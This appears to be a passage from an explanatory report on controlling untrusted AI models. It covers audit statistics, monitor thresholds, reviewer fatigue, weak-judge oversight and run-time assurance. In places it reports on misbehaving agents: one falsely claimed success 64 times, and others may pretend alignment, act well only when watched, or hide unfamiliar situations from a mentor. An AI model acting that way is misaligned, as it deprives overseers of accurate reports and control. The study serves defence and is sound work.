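So the √T bound is a reason to expect retraining to work, but the company still has to check whether it does. In a low-stakes setting, it can check by using the model, because single errors do little harm. If audits show that the error rate stays flat or rises after several rounds of retraining, the company can stop using the model.

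### When the training signal is wrong

Retraining moves the AI towards whatever its judges reward, so if the judges are wrong about some cases, the AI that scores best is wrong about them too. These errors account for the ρε′T term in Buhl and colleagues' bound, where ε′ is the share of cases that the AI still gets wrong after training.

The bound per decision is ρk/√T + ρε′, and only the first term shrinks as the system makes more decisions. With the earlier figures of $100 per decision, a latency of 50 and an ε′ of 1%, the first term falls to 10 cents after 2.5 billion decisions, but the second is still $1 per decision, or $2.5 billion in total. Lowering the second term requires a better training signal, because more use, faster retraining and better optimisation don't reduce it.

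Whether an auditor's errors are random or systematic matters more than how many it makes. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training. Suppose an auditor gives the wrong verdict on one case in ten, at random. Among a thousand similar cases, about 900 verdicts push the AI in the right direction and 100 in the wrong one, so it still learns the right behavior, but more slowly. Now suppose the auditor always approves refunds that come with a fluent explanation, and that these make up one case in ten. Every verdict on a bad refund with a fluent explanation then pushes the AI in the wrong direction, and it learns to write fluent explanations.

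If a person makes the same error in every audit, more audits by that person don't help. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing human judges in fields such as mathematics, where someone can compare their verdicts with known answers. They admit that the results may not carry over to questions without known answers, and that people may have biases nobody has noticed. They expect getting good human judgments to be one of the hardest parts of their argument.

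Christiano also recognised that the best decision may depend on facts that won't come to light for years, so no judge can calculate the true value of each output. He settled for a weaker aim, that the AI should be expected to do as well as an aligned model, given what is known at the time.

A steady loss of 1% can be acceptable in a low-stakes setting. A company that limits the size of each refund can calculate the most that the remaining errors could cost, even if a misaligned model makes them where they are most expensive. A hospital has no tolerable error rate to aim for if each error could kill a patient.

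### What random audits can establish

Suppose the company audits 3,000 refunds at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. For p = 0.1%, that is just under 5%. A higher error rate would make a clean result even less likely, so the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. If n random checks find no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. For example, a surgeon who has done 30 operations without a death can only conclude that the death rate is probably below 10%. The rule works because, when the failure rate p is small, the chance of finding no failures in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np), which is about 5% when np = 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits the rule to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983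 as "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?"

| Clean random audits | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million actions | Cost at $100 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | $1 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | $10,000 |

For the refund company, 3,000 audits are probably enough. Even at the upper limit, it loses $100,000 of the $100 million at stake, and another 27,000 audits would save it at most $90,000. At ten minutes each, those audits would take 4,500 hours, which would probably cost more than $90,000.

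The same result gives the hospital almost no assurance, since 1,000 fatal doses are compatible with it. If exactly one of the million doses is fatal, a random sample of 3,000 has a 0.3% chance of including it, and the hospital would have to audit 950,000 doses to have a 95% chance. An audit done after the doses were given could reveal the death but not prevent it. If the hospital has to check that many doses, it may as well check all of them in advance.

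The rule of three also depends on several conditions that an untrusted model can undermine:

- The company must choose the audits at random, and preferably after the AI has acted. Otherwise, the AI may behave well only when it expects an audit.
- The auditor must recognise a failure on seeing it. If auditors notice only half of all failures, the upper limit for 3,000 clean audits doubles to 0.2%.
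- The failure rate must stay the same. Audits from a quiet month are poor evidence about the Christmas rush.

The last condition is hard to meet for a protocol that relies on retraining, because each update produces a somewhat different model and the earlier audits were of its predecessor. A company that retrains every night and audits ten cases a day never collects 3,000 audits of any one version. It can pool results across versions if it has reason to think updates rarely make the model worse, but this is an additional assumption.

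The 3/n limit is an upper bound on the failure rate, and treating it as an estimate can lead to bad decisions. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that upper limits chosen for caution may backfire when people use them in further calculations. Suppose human clerks make errors in 0.08% of refunds, and audits of 3,000 refunds handled by the AI found no errors. A manager who compares 0.08% with the AI's upper limit of 0.1% will keep the clerks, although the AI's error rate may well be lower than theirs.

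Winkler and colleagues instead recommend a Bayesian estimate, which combines the audits with prior knowledge. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before the audits, the expected rate after 3,000 clean ones is about 0.033%. Another common starting assumption, also meant to be neutral, gives about half that. Because such assumptions can lead to conflicting conclusions, they prefer to use all the real information available. This seems right for choosing between clerks and an AI that makes honest mistakes. With an untrusted model, people disagree about the prior information, so the cautious limit is easier to defend.

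### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Ordinary online learning algorithms try more or less every kind of behaviour and keep what works, which a surgical robot can't do. Plaut and colleagues therefore studied learners that can ask a mentor for help, such as a human doctor who supervises an AI doctor. In their 2024 model, the learner faces a series of situations, and in each one it either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. It never observes how risky an action was, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

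As the number of decisions grows, the learner's total chance of avoiding catastrophe should approach the mentor's, and the learner should ask questions about a smaller and smaller share of its decisions. Without further assumptions, it can't guarantee both. The paper's first theorem shows that, for any learner whose questions become rarer in this way, catastrophe becomes almost certain in some cases where the mentor would have avoided it entirely.

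The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and nothing learned in one section helps in another. Suppose a learner faces a million decisions across 10,000 sections, and any wrong action carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000. If it asks 1,000 questions, it learns which action is safe in at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the others, so it acts wrongly about 450,000 times, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. A low-stakes learner could ignore errors this small, but here they add up, leaving the learner with about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

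The paper's main positive result shows that both aims are achievable under stronger assumptions:

- An action that the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The difference in risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization.
- The mentor follows a fixed rule from a class that the learner knows, and the class is simple enough for ordinary online learning. Formally, it has a finite Littlestone dimension, or it has a finite VC dimension and the situations aren't too concentrated in a few places. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of answers the rules in a class can produce.
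- The learner can tell how far a new situation is from those it has already asked about.

The algorithm keeps a list of candidate rules and gives less weight to those that don't match the mentor's answers. It occasionally queries the mentor at random to keep these weights up to date. It also queries the mentor before taking any action that it hasn't seen the mentor take in a similar enough situation. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the queries about unfamiliar situations limit how dangerous each mistake can be.

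The number of questions depends on n, the number of measurements needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of decisions. For a million decisions, that is 100,000 questions if n is 1 and about 720,000 if n is 10. Real situations usually need far more than ten measurements, so the mentor would have to answer a question for nearly every decision for a very long time.

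The 2024 paper only deals with avoiding catastrophe, which a learner could do without achieving anything. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues proved that a learner can also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor, in an environment where its actions have permanent effects. They split its regret into the part that comes from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the same situation and the part that comes from ending up in worse situations. A single mistake can lose the learner all the reward from its remaining decisions, so they multiply the measure of irreversible damage by roughly T. Because that measure approaches zero as T grows, the product grows more slowly than T, and the average regret per decision still approaches zero.

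Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which doesn't exist, and when n is large it asks almost as many questions as it makes decisions. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so it offers little protection if the mentor is careless. In the 2024 paper, they suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if nobody can provide a mentor who is almost always safe.

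These theorems also assume that the learner asks for help whenever its rule requires it. An untrusted model might choose not to ask, or might describe a strange situation as a familiar one. A control protocol therefore needs a trusted model, a program or a person, rather than the untrusted model, to decide which actions need approval.

High stakes also weaken the argument from retraining, because a model that behaved well in training may make an unacceptable decision the first time it behaves badly in use. Buhl and colleagues therefore want separate evidence that the model isn't pretending to be aligned during training. They also suggest having the AI propose many candidate actions, so that developers can apply the same scrutiny to these before any take effect. They think this would reduce the risk further but wouldn't be enough on its own.

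The main differences between the two settings are as follows.

| | Low-stakes setting | High-stakes setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Keep the total loss small compared with the total at stake | Keep the chance of even one unacceptable action close to zero |
| Timing of checks | Mostly afterwards, on a random sample | Before any dangerous action takes effect |
| Evidence needed | A limit on the harm from each action, and an error rate from random audits | Proof that the AI can't take dangerous actions, or strong evidence that the checks stop them, including rare and deliberate ones |
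| Role of retraining | The main way to correct the AI's behaviour | Helps to prevent later errors but can't make up for the first |

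## What does a trusted monitor add, and how should its alarm threshold be set?

Random audits find few harmful actions when harm is rare. Suppose an AI takes 10,000 actions a month, 50 of them harmful, and the company has time to review 239. If it picks them at random, it will find about one of the 50. If it instead uses a monitor that flags 80% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones, it will find 40 by reviewing the 239 flagged actions. The company would have to review about 8,000 random actions to find that many.

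An AI's reports of its own failures are unreliable, although asking for them would be cheaper than running a monitor. *CURA* (2026), a paper on alarms for agents that operate computers, compares two agents on 361 tasks. The weaker agent completed 113 tasks and admitted failure 142 times. The stronger one completed 290 and never admitted failure, although 64 of its 331 claims of success were false.

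A separate monitor also has a narrower job than the agent it reviews. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues describe a reviewing agent at OpenAI that approves or denies certain actions by the company's coding agent, Codex. They point out that training pushes the main agent to finish the user's task, so it may treat a required approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether a proposed action should go ahead.

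### Detection and false alarms

The monitor raises an alarm when an action's score exceeds a chosen threshold. Two rates describe its performance at that threshold:

- The detection rate is the share of harmful actions that it flags. The harmful actions it doesn't flag are misses.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags.

Lowering the threshold produces more true alarms and more false ones. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, from no alarms at all to an alarm for every action. A monitor that scored actions at random would produce a straight diagonal line, flagging 10% of harmless actions when it caught 10% of harmful ones. A good monitor's curve rises steeply at first because the monitor catches many harmful actions while flagging few harmless ones. Changing the threshold only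 selects a different point on the same curve. To get a better curve, the company has to use a better monitor or give the monitor more information.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the AI company Anthropic, reports figures for the trade-off between false alarms and missed violations. It describes a monitor that checks actions by Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, before they take effect. A fast first stage, told to block when in doubt, flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own work. It missed 6.6% of actions in a set where the agent really had gone beyond what its user authorised. A second stage reasons carefully about whatever the first one flagged. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%.

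The false-alarm rate is much better established than the miss rate, because harmful actions are much rarer than harmless ones. Anthropic had only 52 real examples of overreach, so the 17% miss rate represents about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Developers can get larger samples by inventing harmful actions. The same two stages missed only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, so the miss rate also depends on the kind of harm. Error rates measured on ordinary behaviour may not hold for a model that tries to avoid detection.

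### Why most alarms are false

In the opening example, the monitor flags 40 of the 50 harmful actions and 199 of the 9,950 harmless ones. Its false-alarm rate is only 2%, but harmless actions are so common that just 17% of its alarms are real.

If *b* is the share of actions that are harmful (the base rate), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

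*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With the same monitor and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the share of alarms that are real falls to 0.4%, or about 1 in 250. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 12,500.

Computer security has had this problem for decades. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits Stefan Axelsson's argument, in a 2000 paper, that an intrusion detection system needs a very low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. According to the 2022 paper, people in the field still don't have a clear idea of how low that rate must be. It recommends studying false alarms as closely as real ones.

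A monitor can be worthwhile even when most of its alarms are false. At $20 per review, the 239 reviews cost $4,780, or about $120 for each harmful action found, which is well worth paying if each action would have cost $1,000.

But people may stop using a monitor that bothers them too often. For this reason, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, accepted a somewhat lower detection rate for OpenAI's automatic code reviewer to reduce false alarms. They made the opposite choice for the automated checks that score a model's code during training, where false alarms don't annoy anyone and catching as many errors as possible matters more.

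### When is an action worth reviewing?

Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost of a review. If a review always settles the matter, the company should review the action when

*pL* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*L*.

If a review costs $20 and a harmful action could cause a $1,000 loss, anything with more than a 2% chance of being harmful is worth reviewing. If the possible loss is $100,000, the cut-off drops to 0.02%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) covers the general problem of making decisions when some mistakes are worse than others.

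A monitor's score isn't automatically a probability. An action that scores 70 out of 100 may have only a 3% chance of being harmful. The company can estimate the actual chance by reviewing a few hundred actions with scores around 70 and counting the harmful ones.

An item can still be wrong after review, so *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds *r*, the probability that this happens. Review is then worthwhile only if *p* > *r* + *c*/*L*. If *r* is 1%, the cut-off for a $1,000 loss rises from 2% to 3%. For items with less than a 1% chance of being wrong, review would do more harm than good even if it were free, because reviewers would introduce more errors than they removed.

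Besides taking up the reviewer's time, false alarms may do other damage, such as delaying good work. In their 2025 post, Trębacz and colleagues subtract this damage when calculating whether a finding is worth showing to a programmer. If the damage is $30 per false alarm, the cut-off for a $1,000 loss rises from 2% to about 5%.

When possible losses differ, a single cut-off for *p* is wrong. A $5,000 payment with a 1% chance of being fraudulent has an expected loss of $50, while a $10 payment with a 20% chance has an expected loss of $2. The company should review the first and allow the second without review. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that a company with time for only *k* reviews should choose the *k* actions with the largest expected savings, and stop early if the next review's expected saving is negative. Each additional review then saves less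 than the one before, so doubling the number of reviewers less than doubles the benefit.

### A worked example

Suppose the company with 10,000 actions, 50 of them harmful, can set its monitor to either of two thresholds. Each review costs $20 and always correctly determines whether the action is harmful.

| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection rate | 80% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 10% |
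| Harmful actions caught | 40 | 47.5 |
| False alarms | 199 | 995 |
| Reviews | 239 | about 1,043 |
| Cost of reviews | $4,780 | $20,850 |
| Misses | 10 | 2.5 |

B costs $16,070 more than A and prevents 7.5 more misses, or about $2,140 per extra miss prevented. B is therefore cheaper overall only if a miss costs more than $2,140.

B should be judged by what its additional catches cost, not by its average of $439 per harmful action caught, because A would have made most of those catches anyway. Only one in 107 of the roughly 800 additional reviews finds a harmful action, so at $20 per review, each additional catch costs $2,140. This calculation applies the rule *p* > *c*/*L* to just the actions that the lower threshold adds.

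The company could also review nothing or everything. Adding the cost of reviews to the cost of misses gives these totals, where the cheapest choice changes from column to column as the stakes rise:

| Cost of one miss | Review nothing | Threshold A | Threshold B | Review everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | $5,000 | $5,780 | $21,100 | $200,000 |
| $1,000 | $50,000 | $14,780 | $23,350 | $200,000 |
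| $10,000 | $500,000 | $104,780 | $45,850 | $200,000 |
| $100,000 | $5 million | $1 million | $270,850 | $200,000 |

Without a monitor, the company can't tell the actions apart, so it should usually review all of them or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) derives this from a simple model in which full review is best if the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of a review. Here the two are equal when a miss costs $4,000, and reviewing all the actions or none of them then costs $200,000. Using the monitor with threshold B would cost $30,850 in that case, about 85% less.

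The same work also covers errors that spread because later actions build on unchecked earlier ones. In that case, reviewing only some actions can be best even without a monitor. In one example, the expected harm is about a third of the cost of a review, and the company does best by checking about a fifth of all actions.

With a full curve to choose from, the company wants the threshold that minimises the expected cost per action,

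*c*(*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*) + *bL*(1 − *d*).

The first term is the cost of reviews and the second is the cost of misses. The minimum lies where the slope of the ROC curve is

*c*(1 − *b*) / (*b*(*L* − *c*)).

At a loss of $2,143, this slope is 1.875. From A to B, detection rises by 15 percentage points and false alarms by 8. The ratio 15/8 is also 1.875, so the company is indifferent between A and B.

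The formula also implies that the company should raise the threshold as the AI improves. If retraining reduces the harmful actions from 50 to 5, the price at which B becomes worthwhile rises to about $21,300, because hardly any of the additional alarms would be real. To adjust the threshold, the company needs an estimate of the base rate, which for an untrusted model should come from recent random audits, not the model's reputation.

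### What the monitor is for at low and high stakes

When a miss costs $100, the monitor's ten misses at threshold A cost $1,000, and reviewing nothing is $780 cheaper overall than using A. But the reviews at A also supply 40 confirmed examples of harmful actions, which the company can use for retraining. If those examples prevent eight harmful actions in later months, the savings cover the difference. In a low-stakes setting, the monitor mainly serves to direct scarce human attention and collect material for correcting the AI.

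The 40 examples include only the kinds of harm that the monitor detects, so the company should also train the AI on cases from random audits.

If a miss instead costs $10 million, the expected loss from misses is $100 million at threshold A and $25 million at B, and the cost of reviews hardly matters. If even one miss is unacceptable, neither threshold is good enough. With 50 harmful actions and a detection rate of 95%, the chance of at least one miss is 92%, assuming the misses are independent. With a detection rate of 99.9%, it is still about 5%. Few monitors are good enough to be the only protection when the stakes are high.

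### Reviewers who get tired

The worked example assumes that a reviewer always recognises harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of that assumption in which 1,053 paid testers reviewed an AI's commands during a coding task. The researchers replaced one command on the screen with a clearly dangerous one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

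The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its monitor could replace manual approval. Still, the gap is very large. If the company's reviewers caught only 13.6% of the harmful actions that threshold A sends them, they would find about five, at a cost of nearly $880 each.

A lower threshold makes review more expensive, and it can also stop fewer harmful actions if the extra false alarms tire reviewers. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the harmful actions they see at threshold A, where one alarm in six is real, but only 70% at the lower threshold B, where one in 22 is. They would then stop 36 harmful actions at A and 33 at B.

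Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect with 125 coding actions. The simulated reviewer makes no errors for the first 25 reviews and then becomes less reliable with each one. The best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. The result follows from a pattern of fatigue that Turan assumed and did not measure in people, so the exact percentages mean little. Anthropic's experiment makes the general pattern more believable.

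*Queue & AI* (2026) models review as a queue in which each minute spent on one item delays everything behind it. In this model, each review causes more total delay when the queue is longer, so reviewers should let more items through unchecked as the queue grows, even though more errors then escape.

To limit the load on reviewers, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends capping the number of reviews per person, and slowing or pausing less important agents when alarms exceed that cap. It also recommends slipping known bad actions into the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. The company can then use that rate in its threshold calculation instead of assuming that reviews are perfect.

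### Checking before or after an action

Checking each action beforehand prevents more harm than checking it afterwards, but it makes the AI wait. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how much of the harm the company could undo later.

At threshold A, the choice between checking actions beforehand and afterwards depends as much on the share of a loss the company can recover as on the size of the loss. If each harmful action causes a $1,000 loss, checking beforehand prevents $40,000 of harm and delays 199 harmless actions. If the company can recover 90% of a loss after the fact, checking afterwards saves $36,000. Checking beforehand saves $4,000 more, which justifies the delays only if each one costs less than about $20. If the company can recover only 10%, checking beforehand is better unless each delay costs more than about $180.

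The speed of a later check also matters because stopping the AI doesn't undo what it has already done, as OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* warns. For monitoring OpenAI's own research, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 more actions in that hour.

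Later checks can use more evidence. Copying a customer list and uploading a file may each be part of the job, but a monitor that sees both in sequence has better grounds for an alarm than one that checks only before the first action.

Companies can combine the two by delaying only the actions that are hard to reverse. Codex does most of its work inside a sandbox, which limits what it can affect. Trębacz and colleagues report that in an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and went ahead without advance review. The reviewing agent checked the other 720 before they ran and denied seven. Claude Code likewise edits files within a project without waiting, because programmers can inspect and reverse those edits later. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves. That advice makes sense only if those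 people review the actions much more carefully than the testers did.

### Can a weaker model judge a stronger one?

Trusted monitoring depends on a weaker model's ability to recognise harm in a stronger model's work. A weaker model may be able to do this, because finding a fault is often easier than producing faultless work. In their 2025 post, Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's code reviewer could catch a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the compute used to write the code. But when they reduced the reviewer's compute, its performance fell faster on code written by AI than on code written by people. The reviewer and the writer were also the same underlying model, so the result shows that checking can take little compute, but it provides little evidence about whether a weaker model can check a stronger one.

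Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied that gap directly in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 models answer about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then had each model judge answers from all 15. Stronger models' errors were harder to detect, but judges recognised their correct answers about as well as those of weaker models. On harder problems, judges more often rejected correct answers but showed no consistent change in how many wrong answers they caught.

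This suggests that a more capable untrusted model mainly lowers a monitor's detection rate, while harder tasks mainly raise its false-alarm rate. A company that upgrades its untrusted model but keeps the old monitor should therefore expect more misses, even if the number of false alarms looks the same. Switching to a better judge doesn't always help, because Zhou and colleagues found cases, on the hardest problems and with the strongest models, where a strong judge was hardly more useful than a weak one.

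*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 AI judges on 200 solutions to recent mathematics competition problems, written by three of the best models of the time. Human experts spent over 500 hours grading the solutions' 1,860 steps and found 780 to be wrong. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 87%, which is the average of its success rates on correct and incorrect steps, so guessing would score 50%. Llama-3.3-70B scored 54%. Its published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. A monitor like this would raise few false alarms, so a company that never tested it on known errors could think it was excellent.

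Larger models were not reliably better judges. The small model gpt-oss-20B scored 75%, well ahead of the much larger Llama model and of GPT-4.1, which scored 56%. A developer may therefore be able to find a trusted model that is weak in general but fairly good at checking one kind of work.

A weaker judge might also do better with debate, in which one model defends an answer and another can attack it before the judge decides. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a version in which a strong model proposes a solution and a second copy of it, the critic, agrees or disagrees. They compared this with letting the proposer argue its case alone, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, all with known answers.

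| Strong model and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7%, 65.2% | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the instructions |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7%, 59.0% | No significant change |
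| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2%, 52.0% | No significant change |

The score gives equal weight to the judge's accuracy on correct and incorrect answers. Where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers they rejected stayed about the same. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a single critique can replace a full debate and takes less computation.

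Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked less themselves once they had a critique to read. This explanation is still tentative because there were only five pairs. The size of the gap in ability doesn't explain where debate failed, since the critic helped Gemini 3 Flash a lot even though Gemini could solve few of the puzzles itself.

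The weakest judges may do better when the models advising them cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a method in which two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. Compared with debate, this method improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but worsened those of two stronger groups by about 3% to 4%. These figures come from only one pair of advising models.

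Oversight looks much harder when the gap between the models is larger. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) modelled chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model that checks the next. With a gap of 400 Elo points between the first overseer and the final system, oversight succeeded 52% of the time in a debate game and between 9% and 14% in three other games. In chess, a gap of that size means that the stronger player should score about ten times as many points as the weaker. The success rates fell further for stronger systems.

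The critics that helped in Elasky and colleagues' experiments were copies of the strong model, which a control protocol treats as untrusted. A trusted critic would probably be weaker and might find nothing that the judge can't see for itself. The company can still use an untrusted critic if the judge checks each objection, for example by running a program on an input that the critic says will make it fail. But the company can't treat a lack of objections as evidence that the work is safe.

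In a low-stakes setting, even a poor monitor can be useful. One that catches only 30% of the 50 harmful actions, with a 2% false alarm rate, finds 15 of them in 214 reviews, at a cost of about $285 per harmful action caught. The company can value improvements the same way. If critiquing every action raised detection from 80% to 90% without adding false alarms, the monitor would catch five more harmful actions. If each miss costs $1,000, the company could pay up to 49 cents per critique and still break even.

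## What should happen when the monitor raises an alarm?

An alarm prevents harm only if someone or something acts on it. The company with 10,000 AI actions a month gets 239 alarms at threshold A, of which 40 are real and 199 are false. It has to respond to each alarm before it knows whether the alarm is real. The response should therefore be strong enough to stop a harmful action, but not so disruptive or expensive that the company can't tolerate 199 unnecessary responses a month.

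| Response | Main cost | Delay | Stakes it suits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log the action and let it continue | Whatever harm the action does | None | Low, where the harm is small or the company can undo it |
| Ask a person | The reviewer's time | Minutes, or overnight if nobody is on duty | Medium to high, if the task can wait and the person can recognise the harm |
| Give the task to a weaker trusted model | Lower-quality work | Usually seconds or minutes | Low to medium, for tasks that the weaker model does reasonably well |
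| Narrow the AI's permissions | Tasks that need the lost permissions have to wait | None for other tasks | Mixed, where a few dangerous actions occur among many harmless ones |
| Halt the AI | All its work until someone restarts it | Hours or more | High, where the next action could do irreversible harm |

Logging is worthwhile only if somebody reads the log, and the company should keep it where the AI can't edit it.

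A company that asks a person to review an alarm also needs a rule for when nobody answers. If an alarm comes at two in the morning, the company could let a $15 refund go ahead after an hour without a reply. But if the AI tries to change the bank account to which the company pays a supplier, the company should block the change if nobody answers.

A weaker trusted model is available at any hour. It should start from the original request rather than the untrusted model's draft, because a hidden flaw in the draft could remain after editing.

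Narrowing permissions lowers ρ, the most harm that one decision can do, for the suspicious action and every later one. For example, the AI could continue to draft refunds while the payment software pays out only those below $20. This helps when an alarm casts doubt on the AI in general, because an AI that has just tried to copy the customer list may try something else next.

Halting the AI is the response that disrupts work the most if alarms are frequent. An AI that runs day and night and takes 10,000 actions a month sets off an alarm about every three hours. If each alarm stopped it for an hour, it would be idle a quarter of the time, and five out of six stops would be responses to false alarms.

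A company can reserve stronger responses for cases with stronger evidence. At threshold A, an alarm has a 17% chance of being real. If a second monitor with the same error rates also flags the action, and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, the chance rises to 89%. Monitors built on similar models probably share many mistakes, so the actual increase would be smaller.

### Run-time assurance

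Engineers of aircraft and other dangerous machines have a similar problem when a controller, such as a neural network or a human pilot, performs well but nobody can prove it safe. Testing alone is rarely enough to show that it is. In commercial aviation, the most serious failures may happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion flight hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a controller meets this standard.

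One solution is run-time assurance, which checks a controller's commands while the machine is running. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe it as a filter that leaves safe commands alone and changes or replaces unsafe ones. A widely used version, the Simplex architecture, has three main parts:

- The primary controller performs well but is unverified.
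- The baseline controller is simpler, and engineers have verified that it keeps the machine safe. For a car, it might just apply the brakes.
- The decision module watches the machine and the primary controller's commands, and switches to the baseline controller when necessary.

In a control protocol, the untrusted model corresponds to the primary controller, the monitor to the decision module, and the fallback to the baseline controller.

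The safety proof covers only the baseline controller and the decision module. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the proof therefore gets no harder as the primary controller becomes more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat it when they change that controller. This would suit AI companies, which often replace their models. But they still want engineers to have some confidence in the primary controller, and they see run-time assurance as an addition to it.

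### Switching in time

A decision module that waits for a violation switches too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't stop in time. They use the example to distinguish states that break no rule at the moment from safe states, from which the car can still avoid breaking one later.

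The central condition is that the switch must come while the baseline controller can still keep the system safe. Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define this with a recoverable region, a set of states with two properties:

1. None of the states in the region is unsafe.
2. If the system is in the region and the baseline controller acts, the next state is also in the region.

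Before each step, the decision module computes the state that the primary controller's command would lead to. If that state is inside the region, the system executes the command. If not, the baseline controller acts instead, and the second property guarantees that the system stays inside. A system that starts in the region therefore never leaves it, even if the primary controller is trying to cause an accident.

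Phan and colleagues tested their design on a simulated rover that drives to a target through a field of obstacles. The baseline controller brakes the rover to a stop. The stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the rover's speed and *a* is its braking deceleration. The rover's top speed is 0.8 metres per second and it brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, so it needs up to 0.2 metres to stop. It must also stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, and the design allows another centimetre for obstacles that stick out between the rover's sensors. At top speed, the baseline controller therefore has to take over before the nearest obstacle is closer than 0.41 metres. At half speed, the stopping distance is 0.05 metres and the limit falls to 0.26 metres.

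The recoverable region depends on what the baseline controller can do. Better brakes would enlarge the rover's region and let the primary controller drive closer to obstacles. Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its baseline controller can only turn off the insulin pump, not remove insulin the patient has already received, so it must take over before the primary controller gives too much.

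The time between checks matters too. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, consider two drones flying towards each other, where the baseline controller moves one of them sideways. Let *D* be the distance they must keep apart, *A* the sideways acceleration, *V* the top speed of each drone and *τ* the longest time between checks. Moving sideways by *D* takes √(2*D*/*A*) seconds, and the drones approach each other at up to 2*V*. The primary controller may therefore continue only while the gap between them is greater than

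*D* + 2*V*(*τ* + √(2*D*/*A*)).

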